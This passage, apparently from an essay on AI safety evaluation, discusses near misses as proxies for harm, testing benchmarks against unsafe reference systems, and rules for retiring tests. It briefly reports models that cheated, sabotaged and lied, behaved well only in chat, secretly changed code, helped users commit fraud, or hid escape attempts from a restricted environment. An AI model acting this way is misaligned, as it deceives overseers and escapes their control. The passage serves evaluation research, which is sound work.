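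The relationship between cheating and sabotage may depend on how a developer trains the model. The Decoder reports on Anthropic research in which strict instructions against cheating made models more likely to sabotage and lie. The researchers therefore tried telling a model during training that cheating was allowed. If this changes what a model learns from cheating, two models that cheat equally often could differ greatly in how often they sabotage. After attempts to correct the problem, one model behaved well in conversation but badly in programming, so a count of minor faults in chat would have missed the bad behavior.

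A stand-in for harm, such as the number of near misses, also becomes unreliable once developers train against it. If a developer penalises a model for every visible attempt to leave a restricted environment, the attempts may stop because the model has become more careful, or because it now tries only when it expects to succeed. In the second case, the model has become more dangerous even though near misses have fallen.

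Near misses are most useful when they share a cause with the harm and only luck or a safeguard prevented it. An evaluator can check the connection between them by testing whether models known to be prone to the harmful behavior also produce more near misses than safe models do. Simulated failures can at least suggest what to test for. In a report on experiments where AI agents secretly changed code or helped users commit fraud, Anthropic treats these cases as early warning signs, not real incidents.

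### A procedure to run at fixed intervals

An evaluator could run the following checks every six months and whenever a major new model appears. The check using the reference systems comes first, because a test that passes most of them has failed regardless of the other results.

| Check | A bad result means | A good result means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe and safe reference systems, mixed and unlabelled | The test can't detect these flaws | It can detect these flaws, but perhaps not others |
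| 2. Freshly written items, or blind repeats of an audit | The published results are unreliable | The procedure didn't noticeably distort the results checked |
| 3. Differences among current systems of similar ability | The test can't help a buyer choose among them | It separates them by something other than general ability |
| 4. Near misses and failures, adjusted for use | The test doesn't predict these faults | It predicts these faults, but perhaps not rarer ones |

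A bad result on only the third check does not justify retiring a test, because the systems may all be good. The fourth check takes longest and will usually be inconclusive for the first few rounds.

Some of the reference systems should stay the same from one round to the next. If more of them start to pass, something about the test or its examiners has changed. Others should be new, because developers' training methods change and old flaws may stop being typical. Sheshadri et al. and Szablewski et al. have released their models publicly, so an evaluator needn't build the whole collection. But examiners may learn to recognise public models, so the evaluator should keep some private.

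Evaluators should decide in advance which results would make them stop using a test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is hard to do later because developers have little incentive to drop a benchmark on which their models look good, and benchmark makers may want to protect their earlier work. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 shows how easily a weak warning can be outweighed. Of two versions of the model, the second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation and employees found that version more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out some of the alignment training, which was the difference between the two versions. A rule written beforehand might not have changed the outcome, but someone would have had to decide how large a decline was too large.

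Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to set procedures for revision, expansion or retirement when they design the test. San Joaquin and colleagues list seven grounds for retiring one:

- saturation
- contamination
- unbalanced test items, which let a model score well by favouring the commonest answer
- too many wrong answers in the key
- a task that no longer matters
- assumptions that no longer hold
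- changes in the meaning of words or labels

They deliberately set no numerical thresholds. The likelihood ratio can supply one. With 20 unsafe reference systems, and assuming that 99% of safe systems pass, a certifier could adopt this rule:

| Unsafe systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | At least 3.1 | Keep the test |
| 3 to 14 | Uncertain | Warn users, revise the test and repeat with more systems |
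| 15 to 20 | At most 1.9 | Retire it as evidence of safety |

The cut-offs are a policy choice. If a wrong pass could lead to deaths, a certifier might demand a ratio of 10 and pay for the larger trial this requires.

A test can be retired in part. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that a maker can often repair a test with contaminated or unbalanced items by removing or replacing those items, while a test built on a false assumption usually has to be dropped entirely. They also want lists of retired benchmarks to depend on how each benchmark is used, so an evaluator might stop using a test to rank the leading products but keep it as a coarse filter.

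In the paper's three-step process, the evaluator assesses the test, publishes a report with the reasons and any replacement, and notifies the people who rely on the test. Developers and benchmark makers can appeal to independent experts. Outside bodies can also start the process, which matters when a benchmark's makers have abandoned it. The paper proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a list for the most dangerous capabilities. Companies selling AI in the EU would then have to update their published documents by a deadline.

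The report should also explain how to interpret old results. If 15 of 20 unsafe systems pass this year and only 2 passed last year, last year's certificates may still be some evidence of safety for the versions they covered. If nobody ran the check last year, a buyer can't tell when the test stopped working and should be as suspicious of the older passes as of the new ones.
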